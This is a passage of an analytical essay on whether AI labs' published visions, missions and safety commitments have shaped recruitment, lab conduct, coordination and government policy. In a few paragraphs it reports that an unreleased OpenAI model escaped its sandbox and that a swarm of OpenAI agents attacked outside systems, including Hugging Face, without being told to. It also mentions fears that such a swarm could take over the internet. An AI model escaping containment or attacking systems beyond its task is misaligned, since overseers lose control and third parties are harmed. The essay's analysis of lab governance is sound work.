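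The participants may already have agreed with the code, or found it too general to settle the cases. Either way, they were working programmers who answered immediately after reading a text about their own profession. If that didn't change their hypothetical decisions, an essay that a developer read last year seems unlikely to change real ones unless something else reinforces it.

### Futures with AI

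For the University of Vienna paper *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy*, researchers in Britain and the United States had people read about a future in which AI either replaces human labour or creates new jobs. Those who read about replacement had less trust in democratic institutions and were less willing to engage politically with AI.

In the climate experiments, by contrast, a frightening future sometimes made people more willing to act. Perhaps people who expect to lose their jobs also feel they have lost influence. This could be a problem for vision documents that present the end of compulsory work as good news. A reader who is promised an income without a job may focus on losing the job, and then be less likely to take part in the political decisions that would secure the income.

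In an experiment in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), AI researchers and members of the public imagined working at a technology company ten years from now and coming to believe that its largest AI model had subjective experience. The information about safeguards differed between versions of the scenario, and respondents then said whether they would support the project. The published statistics imply that the version they read accounted for about 12% of the variation in their answers, while whether they were AI researchers accounted for about 1%.

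So a specific condition in an imagined future can matter to experts as well as to the public. But opposing the project didn't require respondents to give up a salary or a product launch, and the scenario described a moral problem at one company rather than a good society.

### From volunteers to executives

Most of these experiments measured what people said they would do, usually within minutes. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran (2006) pooled 47 experiments that had changed people's intentions. They found that intentions changed by 0.66 standard deviations on average, which led to a change of 0.36 in behaviour. If the same ratio applied to the 0.34 in the second utopia study, behaviour would change by about 0.19. That estimate may be too high for an AI lab, because people could carry out many of the behaviours in the pooled experiments alone.

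Participants in the utopia and climate experiments gave up at most a dollar of real money. An executive who delays a model may lose customers, investors and staff, and an official who raises taxes may lose an election. Both also have advisers, boards and legal duties to consider, and they have usually thought about the subject for years. A short text that influences a volunteer with no strong opinion may have no effect on them. But executives and officials have far more power to bring about the future they read about, so their participative efficacy should be higher. We can't determine from studies of online volunteers which of these differences matters more.

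The experiments also leave out the expectations that matter most for coordination, which are those about what other people will do. Badaan, Jost and colleagues argue in *Imagining Better Societies* that utopian thinking leads to collective action by giving people hope and making them less inclined to defend existing arrangements. They begin with Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech, which about 250,000 people heard together in Washington in 1963. Each person there could see the size of the crowd, whereas a volunteer who describes a utopia alone at a computer learns nothing about what anyone else will do.

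A more useful experiment for AI would combine a vision with the two-lab choice between restraint and racing. Managers from competing firms could play for substantial sums, some after reading a vision. Half of the readers would also learn that their rival had read it. If only this half showed more restraint, the vision would have worked by changing what managers expected of each other. If all the readers showed more restraint, its content would have mattered too. Repeating the experiment with the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma would show whether any such restraint persists when each manager has an incentive to race.

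## Do visions attract talent to AI labs and keep it there?

A researcher choosing between AI labs may have millions of dollars at stake, while the volunteers in the utopia and climate experiments gave up a dollar at most. Researchers can also change jobs without a rival lab's cooperation. If published visions affect important decisions at all, hiring is one of the more likely places to see it.

### What OpenAI's founders wanted

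Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015, later sued the company, accusing it of betraying its founding agreement, and the dispute made many of the founders' emails public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces a May 2015 message in which Altman told Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible. He therefore thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first".

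That December, Musk was drafting the opening of OpenAI's public announcement, which described a nonprofit that would develop AI for the benefit of all of humanity. He told Altman, "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent." *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman*, a guide to the trial exhibits, credits Musk with drafting most of the mission. He had also suggested writing two versions of the announcement, one to win public support and a more technical one for recruits, so at least one of its drafters wanted it to bring OpenAI legitimacy as well as talent.

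Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in an email of 2 January 2016 that OpenAI should share less of its science as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied only "Yup", according to VentureBeat's *5 revealing details from OpenAI's emails with Elon Musk*. TheWrap's *After Elon Musk’s Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* concluded that the company's openness had been mostly a recruiting tactic. That is fair about the science, but Sutskever still said in the same email that everyone should benefit from AI. Openness also gave recruits something more practical than a vision, because researchers who publish their work build a reputation that other employers will pay for.

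OpenAI's founders used pay as well as the mission to attract researchers. When DeepMind seemed ready to compete with OpenAI for researchers, Altman asked Musk whether he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. "I think they're all motivated by the mission here," he wrote, but he wanted to show that OpenAI would take care of them. By February 2016 the founding team had offers of $275,000 a year plus a stake in Y Combinator, the startup investor that Altman ran. One of them, Wojciech Zaremba, told *Wired* that year that he had turned down offers of two or three times his market value, and that they had made him more inclined to join OpenAI. His account suggests that the mission attracted at least one researcher who could have earned more elsewhere.

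### Meta's offers

In the summer of 2025, Meta offered AI researchers far larger sums. Altman said in June that it had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million and that none of his best people had accepted. A Meta executive replied that Altman was exaggerating how many people had got such offers. On 30 June, Zuckerberg named eleven recruits to a new superintelligence lab, seven of them from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. Altman then told his staff that "missionaries will beat mercenaries".

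Amodei said that many people at Anthropic had turned Meta down and that he would not match individual offers. Anthropic's mission may well have helped keep them there. But the company was much smaller than OpenAI, so it had fewer people to lose, and its staff held shares that were rising quickly in value.

Researchers elsewhere turned down very large offers without a vision like *Machines of Loving Grace* to inspire them. *Wired* reported that Meta had approached more than a dozen people at Thinking Machines Lab, a startup founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati, and had offered one of them over $1 billion across several years. At first nobody accepted, but a co-founder, Andrew Tulloch, left for Meta that October. Those who refused may have been loyal to Murati or to one another, or may have thought their shares in the startup would be worth more.

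Zuckerberg published *Personal Superintelligence* a month after naming the first recruits, so its publication could not have attracted them. In his memo announcing their arrival, he had already promised "personal superintelligence for everyone", so he may have described the idea to them privately, and that might have helped to persuade them.

### Mission, reputation and everything else

Anthropic's founding is a better example of people choosing where to work based on their beliefs. Seven OpenAI employees left to start the company in 2021. Former employees told Nolan (2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*) that the group left mainly because they felt OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough. Some also mentioned personal conflicts between Altman and Amodei. Most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community, and many were effective altruists, members of a movement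 that tries to use evidence to do the most good.

None of them could have joined because of *Machines of Loving Grace*, which Amodei published three years later. They also seem to have shared a fear more than a picture of a good society. Similarly, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2026, chose Anthropic for its safety reputation, according to The State of AI. Amodei's essay may have attracted people who would have found a company preoccupied with disaster too gloomy, but there is no good evidence of how many.

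Retention figures are also inconclusive. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that Anthropic kept 80% of its employees for two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. But people who had been at Anthropic for two years in early 2025 had joined before the essay came out. DeepMind kept almost as large a share of its staff without a comparable manifesto, perhaps partly because some of its British staff had contracts that barred them from joining a competitor for up to a year.

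A lab could learn more from its own hiring records. Suppose 60% of candidates accepted its offers in the six months before it published an essay, and 68% in the six months after. If acceptances at a rival that published nothing rose from 50% to 55% over the same period, five of the eight points probably reflect something that affected the whole industry. That leaves three points for the essay, and even those might come from a pay rise. The lab would need to know what else each candidate was considering:

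| Possible attraction | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Published vision | Acceptances rise after publication at unchanged pay, and recruits mention the text unprompted |
| Pay | Candidates change their minds when a rival raises its offer |
| Colleagues | People move in groups or follow a former manager |
| Computing power | Researchers move after a lab changes how much their team can use |
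| Safety reputation | Acceptances fall after a safety scandal, although the vision hasn't changed |

A change in who joins a lab can reflect what the lab is looking for, even if candidates want the same things as before. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), the company's study of its own personnel, found that it had been hiring for a smaller share of junior technical positions as its use of AI agents grew. Its managers were also putting more weight on autonomy and judgment when they hired.

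### Do labs recruit believers or create them?

Whatever draws people to Anthropic, they expect much more from AI than the public does. In August 2026 the company asked its staff and American adults mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reported that 91% of responding staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults. Over half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current job by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

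Selection would produce this gap if people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join Anthropic and stay there. The odds that an adult expected such a discovery were 39 to 61 (about 0.64), while the odds for a staff member were 91 to 9 (about 10). If working at Anthropic changed nobody's mind, believers would have to be about 16 times as likely as other adults to end up on its staff. Most adults would never apply, however. If 70% of the engineers and researchers Anthropic might hire already held this belief (an invented figure), believers in that group would have to be only about four times as likely as the others to end up on its staff.

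Better information would produce the same gap. Anthropic's staff use the newest models every day, and the company has unreleased models far more powerful than its products, as Mills reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026). An Anthropic mathematician has since used one of them to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years, so the staff's confidence in August now looks well founded.

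Sacher and colleagues lean towards experience as the explanation. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of Anthropic's staff but only 26% of US adults said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. These answers make it less likely that the staff simply have an unusual theory of how AI affects the economy. But they don't rule out selection, because someone who finds AI extremely useful has more reason to apply to an AI company. Colleagues may also persuade one another, and people who own shares in a company have reason to believe in its product.

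The two surveys differed in ways that could exaggerate the gap. Park (2026) explains in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a Korean summary of the research, that the 10,980 adults came from an opt-in online panel, while 1,334 employees answered an internal poll. The adults could say they didn't know, and the researchers left out the 12% to 21% who did so on each question. Counting those people as not expecting a Nobel-level discovery would lower the 39% to between 31% and 34%. When the polling firm repeated the question in September, the figure rose from 39% to 44%. None of this comes close to explaining the 52-point gap.

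Anthropic could separate selection from learning by asking recruits the same questions on the day they accept an offer and again a year later. If 91% already expect a Nobel-level discovery when they accept, the company is recruiting believers. If the figure starts at 60% and climbs, recruits are learning from the models or from their colleagues. Asking people who turned the company down would also help.

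Even then, the answers would be about what AI will be able to do, not whether life will be good afterwards. Many of a lab's employees could believe its forecasts and still doubt its vision. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, expects AI to become extremely powerful and puts the chance that it kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

### When staff hold a lab to its mission

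People who join for a mission can cause trouble for leaders who seem to abandon it. In 2017, during negotiations among OpenAI's founders over a new for-profit structure, Sutskever and his co-founder Greg Brockman objected that Musk was asking for too much control. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes their warning against "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to". Musk called this "the final straw" and told them to leave or continue as a nonprofit. Sutskever and Brockman took a risk by objecting, because Musk was a major donor and OpenAI had concluded earlier that year that it would need billions of dollars for computing power, but they were also protecting their own share of control.

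OpenAI's mission of "the benefit of humanity" doesn't specify who should run the company, so people with opposite demands can appeal to it. After the board fired Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned, and Altman was back within days. The employees' letter accused the directors of saying that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. Many employees also stood to lose money, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion.

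Individual departures have sometimes changed how a lab behaves. Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. After a public outcry, OpenAI released former employees from such promises and said it would not take back their shares. This example passes more of the tests than most do, because he was willing to give up the money and the company changed a specific policy. However, the policy covered what former staff could say, not how OpenAI built AI.

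Jan Leike, who led an OpenAI safety team, resigned the same spring, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. He joined Anthropic within two weeks. A researcher like him needs computing power to pursue the mission, so the two motives are hard to separate.

Coxon went further and left the industry in September 2026, accusing both OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He told Mills (2026, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*) that he had worked at Anthropic for only four months and resigned two months before his shares would have vested. Leaving cost him that equity, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. He said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of competitors,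 but he feared the pressure to race would eventually make it do so.

Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger and stayed. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman described the choice between leaving an organisation and staying to argue as one between exit and voice, and noted that the members who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave. If that happens at an AI lab, each resignation over safety draws attention to the problem but leaves fewer people inside to argue about it. Dissenters who start a rival lab, as Amodei did, also make it riskier for any one lab to hold back.

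By November 2026 the dissent had spread well beyond a few resignations. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether. Several employees feared that executives would put profits before safety. Two dozen sources are enough to establish a serious argument, but not to show how many of the companies' thousands of employees share these fears.

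OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it had delayed training a recent model to allow for more security work. Employees may have influenced these decisions, but both companies had other reasons for caution, because unreleased models had already caused serious incidents, including a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face. A record of managers changing a release date after staff objected would be much better evidence of employee influence.

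Anthropic's employees have some formal power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, describes a special class of shares that lets them vote on a few matters. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder business, while an independent trust can appoint a majority of the board. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees who joined for the mission could use this power to defend it, but they could also help the founders overrule the trust, which is meant to protect the mission.

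Employees' influence may also depend on how easily the company can do without them. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, and former staff told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August its AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Threatening to resign gives employees less influence if agents can take over their work, although the researchers also found that people's ability to read and check what the agents produce had become the bottleneck.

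## Have AI labs acted on the visions they publish?

OpenAI had publicly promised its safety team 20% of the computing power the company had secured, so Jan Leike could cite a specific figure when he complained that his team couldn't get enough. The labs' visions contain few numbers like that, but they do describe desired outcomes, which we can compare with what the labs went on to do.

### The five areas of *Machines of Loving Grace*

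Amodei picked five areas in which he thought AI could improve people's lives most directly. Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* called the result one of the "most sophisticated and concrete treatments yet" of what it would mean for AI to go well. AI for Less Suffering, a website that catalogues claims about AI, highlights two of the boldest figures: a human lifespan of 150 years and, as "a dream scenario", 20% annual economic growth in poorer countries.

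Amodei included such details because he thought they would advance discussion. In January 2026, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that he had also wanted to give people "something inspiring to fight for". But in 2024 he had said he would keep talking mostly about risks, because he thought market forces would deliver many of AI's benefits anyway, while the risks depended on what people chose to do. On his account, much of the future he described would therefore arrive even if Anthropic never acted on the essay.

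| Area | Hope in the essay | What Anthropic did later | Commercial reason to do it anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and health | Cures for most diseases | Free credits for researchers; a version of its Claude models for life sciences (2025) | Strong |
| Neuroscience | Cures for most mental illness | Partnerships with two institutes that study the brain, among other things (2026) | Moderate |
| Economic development | Very fast growth in poor countries | An agreement with Rwanda on health and education (2026) | Moderate |
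| Peace and governance | Democracies keep the lead in AI | Cut off Chinese-owned customers (2025); refused two military uses (2026) | Weak |
| Work and meaning | People find purpose without needed jobs | Regular data on how AI affects work (from 2025) | Some |

Anthropic has done most in biology, where it also had the most to gain. Drug companies such as Sanofi pay for Claude, and the free credits for academic researchers came to at most $20,000 each. Neither Google DeepMind nor its parent company had a comparable manifesto, but DeepMind had solved much of the problem of predicting proteins' shapes by 2020, and its parent founded a drug-discovery business the following year. Some of Anthropic's work in biology has little to do with cures. McPhillips (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, reported that the company had blocked multiple accounts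 whose use of its models could have supported bioweapons. That follows from its risk policies, which it would have needed even if Amodei had never written about curing diseases.

The efforts on poverty and mental health are small compared with the essay's hopes. An agreement with the government of Rwanda, a country of about 14 million people, falls far short of 20% growth across the developing world. A reviewer for Daily Maverick (2024) wasn't sure what to make of the essay's section on work and meaning, and suspected that Amodei wasn't either. Anthropic's data may help officials anticipate job losses, but the company has no obvious way to replace the income or sense of purpose that workers would lose.

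The actions that cost or risked revenue all concern governance. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies that were majority-owned by Chinese firms. An executive told the *Financial Times* that this would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The decision fits the essay's advice that democracies should keep their lead. In February 2026 the company refused to let the US Defense Department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which also threatened the company's business with military contractors.

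Anthropic could have made both decisions without the essay. OpenAI had already blocked users in China in 2024, though its restrictions were narrower than Anthropic's later ones. In June 2024, four months before the essay came out, Anthropic had told government customers that its bans on weapons and domestic surveillance would stay in place. Amodei's beliefs probably shaped both decisions, and the essay is good evidence of those beliefs, but publishing it may not have changed anything he did.

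### What Altman and Zuckerberg did next

In "The Intelligence Age", Altman argued that the world needed far more chips and energy, or AI would become a scarce resource that people fought over. Four months later OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres. The plan closely matches the post, but a company that sells AI and believes larger models work better would want those data centres anyway. Altman had also been seeking money for chip factories before he wrote the post.

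*The Gentle Singularity* is easier to check because Altman put his two steps in order: solve alignment, then make superintelligence cheap and widespread. OpenAI has worked on both at once, releasing stronger models to hundreds of millions of people while alignment remained unsolved. It could reply that none of the models it had released was superintelligence, so the second step had not begun. Heath (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that the company had paused its frontier training after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The pause puts safety first, as the essay recommends, but the model's escape is a much more likely reason for it than an essay published the year before.

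Zuckerberg's 2025 letter promised personal superintelligence for everyone. Meta has kept offering its assistant free in apps that billions of people use, but it was already doing so when he wrote the letter. The letter also warned that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly, although Zuckerberg had argued at length for open-source AI a year earlier. In April 2026 Meta's new lab released its first model, Muse Spark, without letting outsiders download it. That decision matched the letter's new position, but keeping a model private also stops competitors from using it for free.

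Zuckerberg's letter of August 2026 required more of Meta, since it gave the directors power over releases. If the directors held back a model that he wanted to launch, that would be strong evidence that Meta had acted on the letter.

### Promises specific enough to break

OpenAI's 2018 Charter is much more demanding. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions. It said it would stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start assisting it if that project came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

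OpenAI promised in its charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, but it has never done so. It came closest in November 2023, when the directors who had just fired Sam Altman approached Anthropic's Dario Amodei about merging the two companies. He declined, and the directors did not publicly cite the promise. By 2026 an outsider could argue that the conditions for it were nearly met. Amodei wrote in January that powerful AI might be only one or two years away, and in September *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) judged that Anthropic was winning the race. But OpenAI could answer that Anthropic had the wrong values or a less than even chance of success, and the charter leaves both judgments to OpenAI. Other labs could never count on OpenAI's help, so the promise gave them little reason to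 slow down.

When OpenAI restated its principles in April 2026, it no longer mentioned stepping aside, as Euronews (2026) noted. In the principle on adaptability, Altman promised to be open about "when, how, and why" the company's principles change, but The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* noted that the same principle explicitly reserves the right to change course. Gioino (2026) reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the company also dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit business.

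In July 2023, OpenAI promised Leike's team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, to be used over four years on "superalignment", the problem of controlling AI much smarter than people. Ten months later, Leike and his co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, had left and the team no longer existed. *Fortune* then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests.

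Even if OpenAI had kept this promise, the team would have received less than it seemed to offer, because the 20% applied only to computing power secured by July 2023. If the company had secured 100 units by then, it owed the team 20, or an average of five a year. If it then acquired another 900 units, those 20 would be only 2% of the total. The wording also left room to argue about when the team should get its share. Still, the promise included a specific number, so people could see that OpenAI had not kept it.

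### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. This commitment did not depend on what other labs were doing.

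Anthropic replaced that commitment on 24 February 2026. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reported that the company cited "heightened competition" and weak regulation. An executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* said it made little sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead". In the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The careful developer also loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models, and the world may end up less safe. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen".

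The new commitments depend on what Anthropic's rivals do. If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, delaying if necessary. Neither commitment requires a pause when a careless rival is close behind, although the policy says Anthropic would "strongly consider" one.

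This is how a lab would behave in the stag hunt, where restraint benefits a lab only if it is confident enough that the others will show restraint too. The argument for this approach is reasonable, but the conditions are hard to meet because Anthropic needs strong evidence about all its competitors. One secretive lab is enough to release it from the second commitment, and the labs most likely to be secretive about their safeguards are the ones that most need restraining.

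In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now considered every lab's safety commitments worthless. In November, just before the company was due to sell shares to the public, *The MisAnthropic Statement* accused it of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Signatories include Judea Pearl, a Turing Award winner, and Nate Soares, who wants to stop the development of superintelligence. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, noted that the accelerationist known as Beff Jezos also signed.

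Anthropic did weaken its policy, but not quietly. It announced and explained the new version, and it keeps a public list of every change. The broader complaint is harder to answer, because a promise to pause is useful mainly when competition makes pausing difficult, and Anthropic withdrew its promise over that difficulty.

Nine months after withdrawing the promise, Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model until at least January, Lotz (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. The company will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Such a delay risks losing customers and investors to competitors. OpenAI's pause in August carried the same kind of risk, and no published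 promise required it. The labs' written commitments have been a poor guide to when they would slow down.

### Have visions brought the labs together?

The labs came closest to acting together on 12 September 2026. That morning Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which proposed that each lab give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a global agreement. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, all publicly endorsed the essay's direction within nine hours.

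The leaders' statements seem similar to the loudspeaker announcement in the butcher and baker experiment, because each leader could see what the others had said and knew that the others could see it too. But they had endorsed only a direction, and Hassabis said that the details still needed work. Berkowitz wondered whether they would even agree on what "slow" meant.

It is hard to credit the earlier vision with prompting the essay. The essay opens with cures and abundance, but Amodei says he changed his mind because AI was speeding up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems, including Hugging Face's, without being told to. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. A warning accompanied by a plan persuaded his rivals.

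The labs had also started to act before Amodei published his essay. OpenAI had already paused training, and Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported the day before the essay that Altman had talked to staff about a voluntary pause with other labs. The phrase "pace the frontier" came from an earlier open letter, which AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* quotes. In the two-lab model, confidence in restraint may already have been close to the threshold, in which case a small push from Amodei would have been enough to cross it.

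By late November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and had delayed its next model. The same day Anthropic announced this, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. In September, OpenAI representatives had told reporters that they had discussed a pause with Anthropic and Google, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). The labs are acting in parallel, but they have published no agreement under which each stops if the others do. Amodei thinks some useful forms of coordination would face legal obstacles without government support.

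The government did broker one shared programme. On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on "Super Intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described it as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Seven weeks earlier, Zuckerberg had used his letter to urge other labs to give their boards power over releases. He attended the signing at the White House, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that he spoke there about auditing and the need to build public confidence.

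Of the labs' visions, this one is the most likely to have helped developers coordinate. The timing fits, and the accord includes something he had specifically asked rivals to do. However, the idea is not distinctively his, since boards and outside auditors already oversee risk at banks and many other companies. A draft of the accord that borrowed from his letter would show how the letter influenced it. The accord also commits its signatories to little. Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it creates no binding rules, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

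Narrower documents have a better record of prompting action. Within eight months of Anthropic's first scaling policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar frameworks that tied safeguards to dangerous capabilities. According to GovAI, such frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Other labs could copy the policy section by section, which they couldn't do with an essay about a century of progress compressed into a decade.

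Amodei offers another explanation of how one lab's practices spread. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that when a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. A practice that helps one lab recruit would then also push its rivals toward adopting it. He names no practice or company, so nobody can check how often this works. It also depends on recruits caring more about a practice, which a rival can adopt, than about a picture of the future.

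### Do visions speed up the race?

A vision could also push labs in the opposite direction, by making the rewards of racing look larger. In a passage from *Machines of Loving Grace* that Lockwood quotes, Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to gain a clear advantage in AI, partly by "scaling quickly". A competitor could take that as a sign that Anthropic did not intend to wait.

There is much less evidence that any lab sped up because of a vision it published. The race was well under way by the time Amodei and Altman published their visions in 2024. OpenAI's founders set out in 2015 to beat Google, and Google hurried out a chatbot after ChatGPT became popular in late 2022. Meta made its enormous pay offers to researchers before Zuckerberg published his letter. DeepMind has raced without a comparable manifesto, and labs with and without visions have behaved much alike.

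Products and revenue forecasts are more likely causes than published visions. Amodei accepts that Anthropic "accelerates the field" when it is ahead, but he is referring to the company's position, not its essays. Investors can also read more direct accounts of the potential returns. Karpf notes that Anthropic was claiming a potential market of $30 trillion as it prepared to sell shares.

These comparisons would miss a small effect that the essays had on every lab, because DeepMind's managers could read them too. A board paper that justified a larger data centre by citing a rival's essay would be much better evidence.

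## Have governments taken up what labs' visions proposed?

OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper left its main steps to legislators, so we can look for its influence in what politicians did next. Within eleven weeks, President Trump had praised the idea of a public stake in AI companies and a senator had introduced a bill to create one. But Altman had already been offering shares privately since 2025. By early December, there was still no sign of a federal fund that owned part of any AI lab.

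### An old idea and a private offer

Alaska's oil fund was an obvious model for OpenAI's public wealth fund. Trump had also called for a national fund in September 2024, while running for president. Fortune (2024) compared his idea with the policy analyst Matt Bruenig's plan to give every American a share in a fund of stocks, bonds and property. People could not sell their share, but it would pay them a dividend. In February 2025, Trump signed an order on a sovereign wealth fund, which is a state-owned investment fund. WinBuzzer's *OpenAI Pitches Government Stake Ahead of IPO* (2026) treats this order as the framework for the later talks about OpenAI.

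Altman reportedly took his own idea to the administration early in 2025. A person familiar with the talks told Semafor that he imagined a cross between the Alaska fund and Trump Accounts, the government's investment accounts for children. He seems to have raised it with Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Tom's Hardware. The administration soon began buying stakes in technology companies anyway. It took 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, and *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) notes that it also acquired a stake in IBM.

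OpenAI published its version of the idea on 6 April 2026, in its 13-page paper. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, explain that the fund would hold a stake in AI-driven growth across many companies, and that people could benefit without any investments of their own. OpenAI described the paper's ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory" and planned to host discussions at a new workshop in Washington. By 9 June, OpenAI had received more than 400 responses.

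### Sanders, Trump and the 5% offer

At the beginning of June, Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, proposed that the public own half of the largest AI companies. On 4 June the news site NOTUS revealed Altman's earlier pitch. The next day Trump told reporters that a public stake would make Americans partners in the AI revolution and "make 'em rich", as Axios' *Trump* (2026) reported. He also said that if people gained from AI's success, "they're going to like it better".

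Trump's statement that he had been speaking to AI companies about the plan surprised some of the leading firms, according to four people cited in Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk*. Two months after publication, OpenAI's paper had evidently not led its rivals to expect a shared fund. Its rival Anthropic was "sitting it out", according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026).

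Officials hadn't agreed on a design either. Semafor's *Trump officials discussed structuring government equity stakes in AI companies* reported that Bessent wanted to put AI shares into Trump Accounts, where they would belong to individual children. Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund, in which the state would keep the shares and decide what to do with the returns. A meeting Trump had promised with the companies' chief executives had not yet taken place.

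Sanders introduced his bill on 18 June. He and Altman had met around the time the plan was announced, so they may have influenced each other. But *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sanders' office, cites Norway and Alaska as precedents and doesn't mention OpenAI. Sanders also wanted the power to slow AI down, which a fund paying out returns would not provide. Altman liked the idea of a public fund, but Sanders' version would take control away from people like him. Industry supporters of such a fund had stakes of 1% to 5% in mind.

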